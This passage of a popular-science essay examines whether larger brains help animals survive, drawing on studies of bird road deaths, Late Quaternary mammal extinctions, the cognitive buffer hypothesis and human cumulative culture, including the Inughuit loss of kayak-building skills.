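Roads are also new to birds in evolutionary terms. *Brain size in birds is related to traffic accidents* estimates that the share of dead birds killed by traffic fell from 60% among those with the smallest brains for their size to zero among those with the largest. But the correlation was fairly weak, and birds that feed beside roads run a greater risk whatever their brain size.

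The evidence on extinction is harder to interpret. A large brain may help an animal avoid hunters or find food when the climate changes, but species with large brains tend to breed slowly and so recover slowly from losses. In *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction*, Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues (2022) compared 291 living mammal species with 50 that died out between about 115,000 and 500 years ago. Brains do not fossilise, so the researchers measured the space inside the skulls. The difference in brain size between living and extinct species of the same body size depended on how the researchers made the comparison.

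| Comparison | How much larger the brains of living species were |
|---|---|
| All species together | 83% |
| Allowing for differences between orders, such as carnivores and primates | 53% |
| Allowing for the whole family tree | 14% |

Much of the difference therefore depends on which branches of the family tree lost their large animals. Giant ground sloths, which had small brains for their size, weighed up to 4.6 tonnes, but their largest living relative in the study is a 24-kilogram anteater. Elephants, which have large brains, survived and weigh almost four tonnes. Many of the small-brained animals lived in South America and Australia, where they had no experience of human hunters, so small brains may not have been the main reason they died out. Body size alone explained 81% of the variation in which species survived, and adding brain size raised this only to 84%.

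Alejandro Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues reached a different conclusion in 2016, using 474 living species of mammals. They found that larger brains made species more vulnerable to extinction indirectly, through longer pregnancies, later weaning and smaller litters, and they found no offsetting direct benefit. Dembitzer and colleagues reply that slow breeding can't have been decisive in the past, because the large-brained species were the ones that survived. But slow breeding could have harmed those species while other advantages of their brains outweighed the harm. Dembitzer's study also measures which species actually died out, while Gonzalez-Voyer's measures which species conservationists consider to be at risk today, often from threats such as deforestation that animals can't escape by being intelligent.

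### When a larger brain pays

The cognitive buffer hypothesis is the idea that intelligence protects animals when conditions change. An animal whose usual food disappears can survive if it finds another kind or remembers where food was available before. How much this helps depends on how often conditions change. Suppose that good learners among birds raise nine chicks every year, while bad learners raise ten in normal years but only five when their usual food fails. The good learners do better in the long run only if the food fails more than about once every seven years. If food is so scarce that good learners can raise only seven chicks a year, it has to fail more often than every other year.

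Real birds fit this reasoning fairly well. Sayol, Maspons and colleagues studied more than 1,200 species in *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds* (2016) and found larger brains in those whose surroundings vary more. Their reconstruction of the birds' evolutionary history suggests that species evolved larger brains after moving into more seasonal regions, though some may already have had large brains when they arrived.

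Intelligence is only one way to survive a hard winter. *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats* points out that grouse stay in cold northern forests all year with small brains. Some grouse can digest and live on conifer needles, which are poor food but never run out, so these birds do not need to work out where else to find food.

Long lives also make learning more valuable, because an animal that learns something early has more time to use it. *Longevity is associated with relative brain size in birds* (Minias and Podlaszczuk, 2017) compared 384 species and found that those with larger brains relative to body size had longer maximum lifespans. This could mean that long life favours large brains, that large brains prevent early deaths, or both. The relationship between species need not hold within one, since the flies bred for learning were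 short-lived.

Food supply limits both brain size and learning. *Counter-gradient variation and the expensive tissue hypothesis explain parallel brain size reductions* found smaller brains in mice and rats living high in the mountains than in their relatives lower down. Food and oxygen are both scarce at high altitude, so the animals have less of each to support their brains.

The kind of intelligence matters as well as the amount. *The quick are the dead* describes an experiment in which researchers taught young pheasants which of two choices brought food, then switched the reward. The birds that were slower to change their choice survived longer after release into the wild. Giving up a habit quickly may do a bird more harm than good, at least where the habit usually works. If so, a test that scores faster learners higher would rank these pheasants in the wrong order for survival.

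### Culture and the human case

Humans had most of the conditions that make a large brain worthwhile. They lived a long time, ate many kinds of food and moved into very different climates. But their large brains did not lead to a large population at first. People had brains of about the modern size some 300,000 years ago, yet there were probably only a few million of them until farming began about 12,000 years ago. Neanderthals had brains as large as ours and died out, while *Homo naledi*, with a brain less than half the size of ours, lived at about the same time as early members of our species.

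Joseph Henrich argues that accumulated culture explains most of the human expansion. People copy useful methods from each other, improve them slightly and pass them on. After many generations, they can have tools and recipes that nobody could have invented alone and nobody fully understands.

One of his examples comes from the Inughuit of north-west Greenland. An epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the older people who knew how to make the group's most complicated equipment. The survivors could no longer make kayaks, bows and arrows, or three-pronged fishing spears. Their numbers fell, and they did not recover these skills until about 40 years later, when a group of Inuit from Baffin Island arrived in the 1860s and taught them again. The survivors were presumably as intelligent as their parents and urgently needed the equipment, but they could not reinvent it.

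A comparison of children with apes also supports Henrich. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children and chimpanzees did equally well on problems about space, quantities and causes, getting about 68% right. On social tasks, such as copying a solution or following a pointing finger, the children got about 74% right and the apes only about a third. The results suggest that the ability to learn from others develops very early in people. They do not show that adults reason no better than chimpanzees, because toddlers are far from adult intelligence.

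The psychologist Steven Pinker gives individual reasoning a larger role. He argues that people understand cause and effect well enough to devise traps, poisons and weapons within a lifetime, whereas plants and animals need many generations to evolve new defences. In his view, language and cooperation evolved along with this ability because information is more useful to people who can share it. He also thinks culture accumulates partly because individuals can invent things, judge which ones work and explain them to others.

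The Inughuit case fits both accounts. Intelligence alone did not bring back the lost skills, as Henrich would expect. But people had to invent and improve the kayak, and the survivors needed considerable intelligence to learn how to build and use one. Chimpanzees have traditions too, such as cracking nuts with stones, but these have stayed simple. Accumulated culture can explain why humans spread so widely long after their brains had stopped growing, but not how they became able to accumulate culture.
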